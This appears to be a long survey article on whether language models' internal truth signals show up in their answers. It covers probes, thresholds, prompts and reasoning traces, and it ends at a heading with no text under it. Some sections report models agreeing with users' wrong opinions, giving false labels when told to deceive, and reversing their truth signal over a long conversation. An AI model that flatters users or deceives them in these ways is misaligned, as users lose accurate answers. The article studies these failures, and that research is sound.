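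Both true statements have higher margins than both false ones, so the AUROC is 1.0. But with the threshold at zero, the model answers YES to all four statements and gets two right. Raising the threshold to 4.5, or equivalently subtracting 4.5 from every margin, makes all four answers correct. This change adds no information about geography and can't correct a mistake in the ranking. If "Oslo is in Chile" had a margin of 5.3, the best possible threshold would get three of the four right.

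Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 logical structures and applied it to the one left out, repeating this for each structure. The threshold was about 2.9, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid. Estimating the correction from prompts with placeholder text instead of real problems raised accuracy only to 55.9%.

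Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.89, and the order of the margins stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The examples mainly stopped the model from favouring YES and did little to improve its logic.

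The wording of a prompt can lower accuracy in a similar way. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). When the margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was no better than guessing, however good the ranking. A threshold fitted for one phrasing also worked less well for another, so this repair would require refitting the threshold for each prompt.

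Larger models in the same family had less need of it:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in its written answers because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO. Marks and Tegmark had made a similar correction to LLaMA-2's verdicts, choosing the threshold so that the model labelled half of the statements true, and gained only a few percentage points. A badly placed threshold can ruin a model's answers, but many models don't have this problem.

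### Wrong threshold, wrong direction or no signal

The margin is a linear function of the model's final activations, which the model multiplies by a fixed set of weights, those for YES minus those for NO. The output layer therefore works like a probe whose direction and threshold were not chosen to track truth, and either can be wrong. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's answers carry no information about the truth, and each calls for a different remedy.

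| Case | Probe | Margin | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong threshold | High AUROC | High AUROC | Move the threshold, or add examples that have the same effect |
| Wrong readout direction | High AUROC | AUROC near 0.5 | Read or change the activations, because moving the threshold won't help |
| No signal | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC near 0.5 | None of these, because there is nothing to recover |

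A signal at right angles to the output layer's direction would produce the second case, because it could be strong and still leave the margin unchanged. In Qwen3-0.6B, this accounts for the smaller part of the loss, a drop in AUROC from 0.96 to 0.89. At 8B the drop is only 0.008. Internal access still has some value in larger models. On the 82 problems that Qwen3-4B answered incorrectly, the probe gave the correct verdict 63% of the time.

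In a test for the third case, Qwen3-0.6B followed an ant's moves on a grid and judged a claim about where the ant ended up. Every false position was the true endpoint of some other problem, so the coordinates alone did not reveal whether a claim was true. With four to six moves, the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54, so there was almost no signal to recover. With two or three moves, the probe reached 0.70 and the margin 0.59. The model answered YES every time at both lengths, so its answers alone could not show this difference. When there is no signal, the model has to compute more, which it may do if it reasons in writing before it answers.

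One result fits none of the three cases. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the AUROC of its margin fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options. An AUROC near zero, unlike one near 0.5, means the answer scores contained almost all of the signal, but with the labels reversed. Swapping the two letters would fix this, but changing the threshold would not.

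### Whether the output scores have lost anything

Many claims that a model knows more than it writes rest on probes that give the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use a small example to show why such probes aren't enough to support the claim. Suppose the correct answer is 0 or 1, with equal probability. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is correct and −1 when 1 is correct, so it answers 0 every time. A probe that reads the correct answer from the activations will be right whenever the model is wrong. But the correct answer can also be read from the score for answer 1, so no information about it has been lost in the output scores.

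A fair test is to train one classifier on the activations and another on the output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, on a task where the model had to recall which word the prompt had paired with a name. On the fully trained model's 193 errors, they detected no difference between the two classifiers. The correct word had the second-highest score in only 43 of these errors, so most weren't near misses. The test was small, and it covered recall from the prompt, not facts about the world.

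This criticism applies only partly to Gekhman and colleagues. A badly placed threshold can't explain the 40% gap they found, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change K. But they compared a trained probe with untrained output scores, and a classifier trained to combine those scores might have closed part of the gap.

Villuri and colleagues raise a more basic problem for studies in which the model writes its answer freely. They had models write their own conclusions to the logic problems, then tried to predict which were correct. When keyword matching judged correctness, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, did about as well as probes. When two stronger language models judged correctness instead, the features did better than the probe on Qwen3-4B's answers, with an AUROC of 0.95 against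 0.82.

This happened because these small models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text. A probe can predict such failures without having found any knowledge of the truth. The result doesn't show that the activations contain no such knowledge, and it may not carry over to larger models whose false answers are complete and fluent. Still, it means that a study of free answers should first check how much the text alone can predict.

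### Errors in earlier steps

A model can also carry a signal about a mistake earlier in the conversation and continue as if nothing were wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of one earlier step with a wrong number, such as one ten times too large. In four models, one of which they also ran in a reasoning mode, a probe distinguished altered from unaltered problems with an AUROC above 0.98. When the researchers left one type of error out of the probe's training, it still detected that type with an AUROC above 0.91.

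The models hardly ever mentioned a problem, and in their standard mode none of the four expressed doubt in any of its 258 answers. When the prompt asked for a confidence score, the models gave only two values, one at each end of the scale, and answers with either score were wrong about equally often. Measures based on the output probabilities detected the altered step little better than guessing, and none had an AUROC above 0.70.

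But the probe couldn't predict whether the final answer would be wrong. Among problems with an altered step, its AUROC for identifying those where the alteration made the answer wrong was 0.47 to 0.53, close to chance. Having the model redo the suspect step reduced the share of problems that set off the probe from nearly all to about a third, but didn't make the answers more accurate. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the signal is readable, not that the models use it or that it causes the errors.

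The models may not have recognised the mistake in any strong sense. Most of the probe's success was present after the first layer, which is very early for a model to have redone a calculation, so the probe may have picked up something shallower, such as a number that looks out of place. The models also solved only 23 to 31% of the unaltered problems, and the alterations lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points, so most of the wrong answers would have been wrong without the alterations.

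### When the user states an opinion

Moving a threshold helps when the output scores rank the answers correctly, but a remark from the user can change the ranking. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1% across models. This average overstates how often the user's opinion displaced knowledge, because some of the models were older ones, such as OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B, that generally do little better than guessing on MMLU and may not have known the correct answer in the first place.

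Agreement with a user's opinion changed by no more than 4.4% in any model when users described themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced. If the models were treating the opinion as evidence, as one might expect of a good predictor of text, they should have agreed more with advanced users than with beginners. The grammatical person mattered more, with "They believe" producing less agreement than "I believe".

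To find out when the user's opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues applied the output layer to the activations of earlier layers, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct option nor the user's had a clear lead in the first ten layers. The correct option began to gain a lead at about layer 16 when the prompt contained no opinion, but when it contained one, the user's option gained the lead instead and was dominant by about layer 19. Swapping activations at the critical layers reduced agreement with the user, which suggests that these layers help cause it.

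"Override" is therefore a slightly misleading term, because the model never formed a strong preference for the correct option that it could then drop. But this method can detect only information that already points towards one of the answer letters. A truth signal in some other direction could have remained intact throughout, as in the case of the wrong readout direction. Checking this would require training a truth probe on the same prompts.

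A single threshold can't repair this failure, because the favoured letter changes with the user's guess. Lowering the score of whichever option the user names would make answers worse when the user is right, as real users often are. A repair may also work for only one kind of agreement. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, on questions of fact and on matters of opinion. It finds that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents the two more separately than Gemma-3-12B-IT does, so a method that stops the Llama model from agreeing with factual errors might do little about flattery.

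### Preference training and indifference to truth

Developers usually finish a chat model by training it on human preferences, so that it gives more of the answers people rate highly. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the result as a model better at telling users what they want to hear. Such training could weaken the truth signal's influence on what the model asserts without changing the signal itself.

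A model like that would be indifferent to the truth, which is different from lying. Suppose a model's activations mark 50 of 100 claims about a product as true. An honest model would assert those 50 and a consistent liar would assert the other 50, so you could predict either model's assertions from its truth signal. An indifferent model might assert every claim that makes the product sound good. Its truth signal would then not help predict what it says, even if a probe could read the signal perfectly.

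The failures described above also occur without preference training. OPT and Pythia, which were trained only to predict text, also agreed with users' wrong opinions. Villuri and colleagues also tested Qwen3-0.6B before instruction training. It already answered YES to nearly everything, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero and an AUROC of 0.91. The 4B model did not have this bias at that stage and was right 91.4% of the time.

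It is harder to tell whether the later training weakened the signal's influence. With the prompt designed for the untrained version, the margin's AUROC was 0.98 for the finished 4B model but only 0.60 for the finished 0.6B model, though the unfamiliar format may explain the low score. Logic problems are also an easy test, because an invalid conclusion is no more pleasing than a valid one. Indifference to truth should be clearest where a false answer would be rated higher than a true one, such as when a customer asks whether a product has a feature it lacks.

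## Instructions and examples that make a model judge truth

Burns suggested prompting a model to consider whether a statement is true. A prompt can raise accuracy in several ways, and researchers can distinguish them by comparing the AUROC of a probe with that of the logit margin, before and after changing the prompt.

| What the new prompt does | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the margin | Average margin |
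| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the model compute more about the truth of the input | Rises | Usually rises | May move |
| Lets more of the existing signal reach the answer | Unchanged | Rises | May move |
| Corrects only the threshold | Unchanged | Unchanged | Moves |

The worked examples that fixed Qwen3-0.6B's answers mostly moved the threshold. Other prompts change the direction along which the activations separate true statements from false ones, which may or may not affect the answer.

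### Asking whether a statement is correct

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, compared bare statements with the same statements posed as questions. One bare statement was "The city of Paris is in France." The question version put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They ran both versions through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a linear probe at every layer on the last token's activations.

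The statements came from nine tasks. Three needed only facts about cities: one used plain statements, one used negated statements, and one used pairs of statements joined by "and". Three involved counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. The last three used equations with one, two or three operations.

For the simple facts, adding the question changed the truth direction almost completely. The directions with and without the question had a cosine similarity close to 0, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the two probes were little more alike than random directions would be. For counting and arithmetic, the two directions were more alike in the last layers. The wording of the question mattered much less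 than whether there was one. Asking "TRUE or FALSE?" gave nearly the same direction as asking whether the model was able to evaluate the statement.

A probe trained on bare statements may therefore fail when a user asks a question. When Poulis and colleagues tested such probes on the question version, the scores for plain and negated facts dropped sharply in some layers, while the scores for arithmetic dropped less.

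Adding the question also made the signal more similar across tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step equations had an AUROC of 0.96 on bare facts, and 1.0 when both the equations and the facts included the question. Probes trained on two-step equations transferred only weakly to bare facts but reached 0.96 with the question.

This doesn't show that the question made the model compute more. On simple facts it had little room to do so, because probes on bare statements were already almost perfect. On harder tasks, where there was room, the question didn't help. A probe trained and tested on three-step equations with the question scored only 0.59. Probes for counting did almost perfectly with two cities, where the model only has to check both, but dropped to about 0.8 with three. Probes trained on easier tasks did poorly on the longer lists whatever the prompt. Asking for a verdict evidently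 can't supply a calculation that the model fails to carry out while it reads. (The probes were linear and read only the last token, so they could have missed a signal stored in another form.)

The effect seems to need both the question and the cue to answer. When a control prompt began with "Is the following correct?" but didn't end with "Answer:", the truth direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. When the prompt ended with "Answer:" but began with "Read the following sentence." or the nonsense "Green table running bright.", the direction moved, but less than with both the question and the cue, and transfer between tasks didn't improve.

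One explanation for the better transfer is that the activations at the cue already contain the verdict the model is about to give, and a verdict of "correct" could look much the same for a claim about a city as for a sum. But Poulis and colleagues didn't measure the model's answers, so we don't know whether the question made them more accurate. The pattern also varied between models. In two Gemma-2 models, the question mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts.

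### Telling a model to think about something

A prompt can also direct a model to think about something without requiring a verdict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, can change their own activations when a prompt instructs them to "think about" a concept or gives them an incentive to. The paper describes models' overall awareness of their internal states as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

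This gives some support to Burns's idea that a prompt can make a model represent something it otherwise wouldn't. But representing a concept is easier than judging a claim. A model could have the concept of truth strongly active while it reads "Oslo is in Chile" and still not work out that the sentence is false. To test Burns's idea directly, researchers would have to find claims with a weak truth signal and see whether the prompt "think about whether this is true" strengthens it.

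### Premises that come before a statement

Most prompts contain text besides the statement, and this text also affects the truth signal. It should to some extent. For example, "The children are wet" is more likely to be true of a picture if the previous sentence says the children are playing in water.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used school science questions to measure how premises affect a model's truth judgments. For example, the premises might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. The statement to judge was then that New York's shortest period of daylight falls in December or, in another version, in June. In Llama-2-7B, one probe gave such statements an average probability of 0.50 without premises, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting premises.

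When the researchers replaced the premises with random characters, the probe's reading moved, on average, about as much as it did with the real premises. Unrelated premises moved it nearly as much. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved the problem. A change in a probe's reading after a new instruction is therefore weak evidence that the model has followed the instruction, unless meaningless text of the same length doesn't produce the same change.

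Schouten and colleagues also showed that the model uses the signal for one sentence when it evaluates the next. When they moved Llama-2-13B's activations for a premise towards "false", the probability for a statement that followed from the premise fell by about ten percentage points at most. In OLMo-7B, instruction training seemed to make the signal depend more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect, and less on the model's own assessment of the premise. If this holds more widely, a false premise in a user's request could distort how a chat model represents everything that depends on it.

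### Opposite day and long conversations

Some contexts reverse the signal in a model's activations that separates factual answers from false ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They supplied both answers to each question and trained a probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to recognise the factual one. With no earlier conversation, the factual answers scored clearly higher than the false ones.

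They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. On new questions, the false answers scored higher than the true ones. The probe may have been tracking which answer was the right one to give all along, rather than truth itself. The right answer to give is normally the true one, but not on opposite day.

To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a second probe on questions from both empty conversations and opposite day, so that it had to identify the factual answer in each. They then tested it on longer conversations that other models had taken part in or written, replayed as if Gemma had produced the replies. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god.

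The probe still recognised the answers to general science questions, but for questions about the topic of the conversation its scores reversed. The accuracy of Gemma's answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Empty conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
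| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The scoring assumes that the model has no conscious experience, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras result doesn't have this problem.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that the model is playing a role and that its knowledge hasn't changed. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and one denying it, the signal switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. A clearly fictional story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect. The reversals were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma, and the 4B version changed little. They tested only a few conversations and didn't show that the signal at the answer word influences what the model writes.

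Anyone writing prompts can take the easy precaution of checking a claim in a new conversation rather than at the end of a long one. Gemma's accuracy on the chakras questions was 77.8% in an empty conversation and zero at the end of the long one.

### Playing a character

A long conversation can reverse the truth signal, but Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a prompt assigning the model a character with false beliefs mostly doesn't. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have believed (for Darwin, that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves) and false statements the character would have rejected.

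When the prompt began with a description of the character, the model answered every question about its identity in character, but the truth probe's readings moved only a little. For all 15 characters, falsehoods the character would have believed scored somewhat higher, relative to their scores without the prompt, than other falsehoods. But their scores stayed close to those of the other falsehoods and didn't cross to the "true" side. Using up to 32 question-and-answer pairs about the character's life instead of the description had a similar but weaker effect.

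The model's behaviour fitted this reading. The researchers made the model assert one of the character's false beliefs, then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Even after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, it stood by the claim only 14% of the time, and it did so less often with prompts alone. It often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character.

Some kinds of training moved the signal further. For example, Sturgeon and colleagues trained the same model on bad medical advice, which is known to make models harmful on unrelated subjects too. After this training, the signal for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people who committed them moved 28% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. Fine-tuning on a character had moved the signal for that character's false beliefs only 5% of the way.

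It isn't clear why the signal reversed in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations but not here. It may be because the model in the replayed conversations had apparently been making claims about the topic for several turns, while a description of Darwin contains no such claims for the model to stay consistent with. The position where the signal was read is a less likely reason. Sturgeon and colleagues read it at the end of a user's statement, not in the model's answer, but they report that reading it in the model's turn made no significant difference. No one has yet tested replayed conversations and descriptions like the Darwin one on the same statements.

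### Instructions to be honest or to deceive

The simplest prompt of all tells the model to be truthful. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, measured its effect on seven models that had to label statements "True" or "False". The neutral prompt began "You are an AI assistant." The truthful one began "You are an honest AI assistant and must always be truthful" and asked for a correct assessment. The deceptive one called the model dishonest and asked for an incorrect assessment. These are the percentages of correct labels on one of the seven test sets, statements from CounterFact:

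| Model | Neutral | Truthful | Deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9 | 75.9 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.6 | 94.5 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70.7 | 66.4 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.3 | 80.4 | 43.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.2 | 62.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 57.3 |

The gain of 5.9 points for Llama-3.1-70B is the largest anywhere in the results. Averaged over all seven test sets, the truthful prompt improved that model by only 0.6 points. Four other models also gained less than a point, and Gemma-2-2B lost about six. (Qwen2.5-7B gained less than a point too, if one ignores a neutral score on one test set that looks like a copying error.)

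This is what one would expect if the models were already labeling the statements as accurately as they could. The neutral prompt didn't encourage false answers, so the remaining errors probably came from gaps in knowledge or badly placed thresholds, which an appeal to honesty doesn't fix. An honesty instruction might help more when the user is pushing for a false answer, or when the model has been trained to be dishonest. Researchers have compared honesty instructions with other methods on models trained this way.

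The deceptive prompt had a much larger effect on most models, but the effect varied. Llama-3.1-8B often gave the opposite of the correct label, and its accuracy on plain factual statements fell from 97% to 10%. Gemma-2-2B scored within about a point of 50% on six of the seven test sets, which is what a model would score if it gave everything the same label. Mistral-7B barely followed the prompt on CounterFact.

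Long and colleagues also trained separate probes under each prompt on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each probe could predict the label its prompt called for, including the wrong label under the deceptive prompt. They infer that the models keep the facts and reverse the answer at a late stage, but the probes can't confirm this. Under the deceptive prompt, the requested label is the opposite of the true one, so a probe that predicts it is also a truth probe with its sign reversed. It could be detecting whether the statement is true or which answer the model is about to give. The result does show that the activations still contain the information needed for a correct answer.

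### The probability of "True"

Self-evaluation means asking a model whether a statement, often its own answer, is true. The usual version goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). The prompt gives the statement, offers the options "True" and "False", and ends with "Answer:". The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next word, so the model doesn't need to write anything.

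P(True) has a weakness, which is that the model may also give some probability to other words. Suppose it gives one statement 0.30 for "True" and 0.10 for "False", and another 0.40 for each. P(True) ranks the second statement higher, although the model favours "True" only for the first. Dividing by the sum of the two probabilities fixes this:

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) = σ(log P(True) − log P(False)).

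The scores become 0.75 and 0.50. The expression in brackets on the right is the logit margin, so this normalised score ranks statements exactly as the margin does. This method of self-evaluation uses the margin without applying the threshold. It can therefore distinguish true statements from false ones even for a model that would write "True" every time, but only if the difference affects the output scores.

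### Comparing a claim after two prefaces

Burns also suggested a prompt that gives the model reason to think a truthful speaker with superhuman knowledge wrote the text. No one can test that version, but Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested a less ambitious one in *Truth in Contrast*. They put a preface such as "The following statement is factually true:" before a claim and measured the probability the model then gave the claim. On its own, this probability was no better at ranking true claims above false ones (AUROC 0.631) than the claim's probability with no preface (0.644).

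What helped was to compare it with the probability of the same claim after the opposite preface, "The following statement is factually false:". The idea comes from Bayes' rule, according to which the probability that a claim y is true is

P(true | y) = σ( log [P(y | true) / P(y | false)] + log [P(true) / P(false)] ).

The first term compares how likely the claim would be among true statements and among false ones. The second depends only on how common true claims are in general. Srey and colleagues estimate the first term with the model's probabilities q for the claim after each preface:

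E(y) = [log q(y | "true" preface) − log q(y | "false" preface)] / L,

where L is the number of tokens in the claim. They average this over five differently worded pairs of prefaces and convert it to a confidence, σ(E + α), where α stands for the second term. It is zero if half of the claims are true.

Suppose the claim "Quito is in Ecuador" has six tokens and a log probability of −18 after the "true" preface and −21 after the "false" one. E is then 3/6 = 0.5, and the confidence is 0.62. If "Quito is in Norway" has log probabilities of −27 and −25.8, E is −0.2 and the confidence is 0.45. The subtraction mostly removes the effect of fairly rare words such as "Quito", which make a claim less probable after either preface.

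Srey and colleagues tested the method on about 6,000 short factual statements, each in eight languages. They used 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters, testing each before and after instruction training. The last column shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of claims that were true.

| Score | AUROC, English | AUROC, eight languages | Calibration error, eight languages |
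| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the claim alone | 0.725 | 0.644 | 0.299 |
| P(True) | 0.618 | 0.591 | 0.339 |
| P(True), normalised | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.206 |
| Two prefaces | 0.778 | 0.689 | 0.115 |

The two prefaces ranked claims best in English and about as well as normalised P(True) overall. Their low calibration error is less impressive than it looks, because dividing by L keeps the confidence close to 0.5. Without the division, the claim about Ecuador would have had a confidence of 0.95. When half of the claims are true, a score that stays near 0.5 has a low calibration error even if it is uninformative. The average squared error of the confidence was 0.241, only slightly better than the 0.25 that would come from answering 0.5 every time.

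These averages also hide a large difference between formats:

| AUROC, eight languages | Before instruction training, plain text | After instruction training, plain text | After instruction training, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True), normalised | 0.782 | 0.751 | 0.550 |
| Two prefaces | 0.736 | 0.678 | 0.652 |

Asking for a verdict worked better than the prefaces in plain text, but in the chat format it was barely better than guessing and the prefaces did better. Chat models can still judge statements, since Villuri and colleagues' margins for the finished Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.98 on logic problems. But a chat model may tend to begin its reply with "(A)" or "The statement is", in which case the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word are a poor measure of its judgment. The prefaces avoid this problem because they don't ask for a verdict.

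The term α acts as a threshold, so changing it doesn't affect the ranking of claims but can greatly affect the calibration. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% and left α at zero, the calibration error rose to about 0.4 in the worst case. With the correct α, it fell to as little as 0.04. A user who doesn't know what share of the claims are false can still use the method to rank them, but shouldn't treat the confidence as a probability.

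Neither form of self-evaluation changes the model's original answer. Someone has to use the score, for example to choose among several candidate answers or to withhold one that scores badly. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that this can be worthwhile, since asking models whether an answer was correct ranked answers better than the models' probability of writing them did. But the scores come from a single pass through the model, so they may be uninformative for claims that take several steps to check, such as a three-step equation.

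## Reasoning before answering

A model can check a claim in several steps if it writes before it answers, and developers now train many models to write a long reasoning trace first. This helps with a three-step equation because the model can write down each result and read it back. The benefit is harder to explain for a question such as who wrote a certain book, which has no steps to work through.

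### Simple questions with reasoning switched on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on such questions with reasoning switched on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference comes from how the model retrieves its knowledge. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question in each mode.

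Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of being correct at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100). If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, pass@100 is only 10%. So when reasoning raises pass@100, it has made the model much more likely to give some correct answers that it would otherwise almost never give.

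Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more at large k, and nearly doubled some values for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. But a model that only varied its guesses more would also do better over 100 attempts, particularly when the answer is a year. This is less likely to explain the gains on EntityQuestions, because the researchers chose question types with many possible answers.

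They found no evidence that questions labelled as complex gained more than simple ones. But the comparison was imprecise, because only about a tenth of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified need more than one step.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how many facts models store but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly. Two questions followed the article's order (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

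GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33%. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only after four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would count as knowing only 66% of the facts. Still, the missing step seems to be retrieval, because reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer but not when it had to pick the answer from a list.

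### Extra computation

A reasoning trace might help whatever its content. The model computes new activations for each extra token, so a longer trace lets it do more computation before it answers.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's trace with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. This is the accuracy of a single attempt:

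| | No reasoning | Filler | Real trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

The last column leaves out 25 and 39 questions respectively, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Even so, meaningless filler text seems to produce much of the gain on a single attempt, though no amount of it matched real reasoning over many attempts.

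Repeating "Let me think." many times in reasoning mode worked better than writing it once in the same mode, so length itself made a difference. The model may also work better in reasoning mode, perhaps because it trained mostly in that mode, but this can't explain the whole gain. When asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, the model answered 2019 both without reasoning and after a single "Let me think.", but gave the correct year, 2018, after the repeated version. Its original reasoning trace for this question also contained nothing useful, only a restatement of the question and a plan to search the web.

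More filler eventually hurt. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, and declined at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000.

Filler also can't lengthen the model's chain of steps as a real trace can. When the model writes out its reasoning, a result computed in its last layer can become a word that the first layer then reads. Filler words are fixed in advance, so they can't carry results back this way. They only allow more parallel computation, which may be enough to look up an author but would probably help less with a three-step equation.

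### Recalled facts

The content of the reasoning trace matters too. On simple questions, the traces rarely contained step-by-step derivations, but they often mentioned related facts. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that recalling these facts makes the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming.

A second model extracted the facts from each trace and removed any that only repeated the question or that identified either the correct answer or the model's own answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash, with its reasoning switched off, then answered the question again with the short list that remained. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. A meaningless list of the same length did considerably worse, so the extra text alone can't explain the result. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list in reasoning mode matched full reasoning with far less text.

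One language model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order. After the line about the tenth king was removed from that list, the model still gave the right name, Birendra. When it was given a meaningless list instead, it named the seventh king.

A list may still mention the answer in another context. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned it, the benefit shrank but remained well above that of the meaningless list. The experiment shows that the facts help, but not that the model always recalls them before the answer. The model may sometimes think of the answer first and then write down related facts.

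Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models trained to reason still recalled more facts when prompted to "think step-by-step", though the same cue did not improve their mathematics. Rewarding correct answers to trivia questions improved recall further, but the resulting reasoning traces didn't look any better reasoned to a human reader. This may be because part of the benefit doesn't depend on the content of the trace.

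### Invented facts

The facts a model primes itself with can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning traces, then compared traces whose facts were all correct with traces that contained at least one false fact.

| | Correct answers after accurate traces | Correct answers after traces with a false fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
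| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers, which would produce a gap even if the invented facts did no harm. So the researchers also compared traces for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate after flawed traces against its success rate after accurate ones and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no difference. If the line passes near the origin, a question answered correctly 50% of the time after accurate traces is answered correctly about 42% of the time after flawed ones. Difficulty therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap in the table.

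This comparison can't fully establish that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since an early mistake in a trace could produce both. Inserting false facts into accurate traces would be a better test. The checking model was also told to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so it could have counted some obscure true facts as errors, although a manual check of 20 facts found no mistakes.

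Choosing only reasoning traces with accurate facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A system with web search could look up the answer instead, so the result is more useful as a hint for training, where developers could reward accurate facts in the trace as well as correct answers.

### Longer reasoning and confident errors

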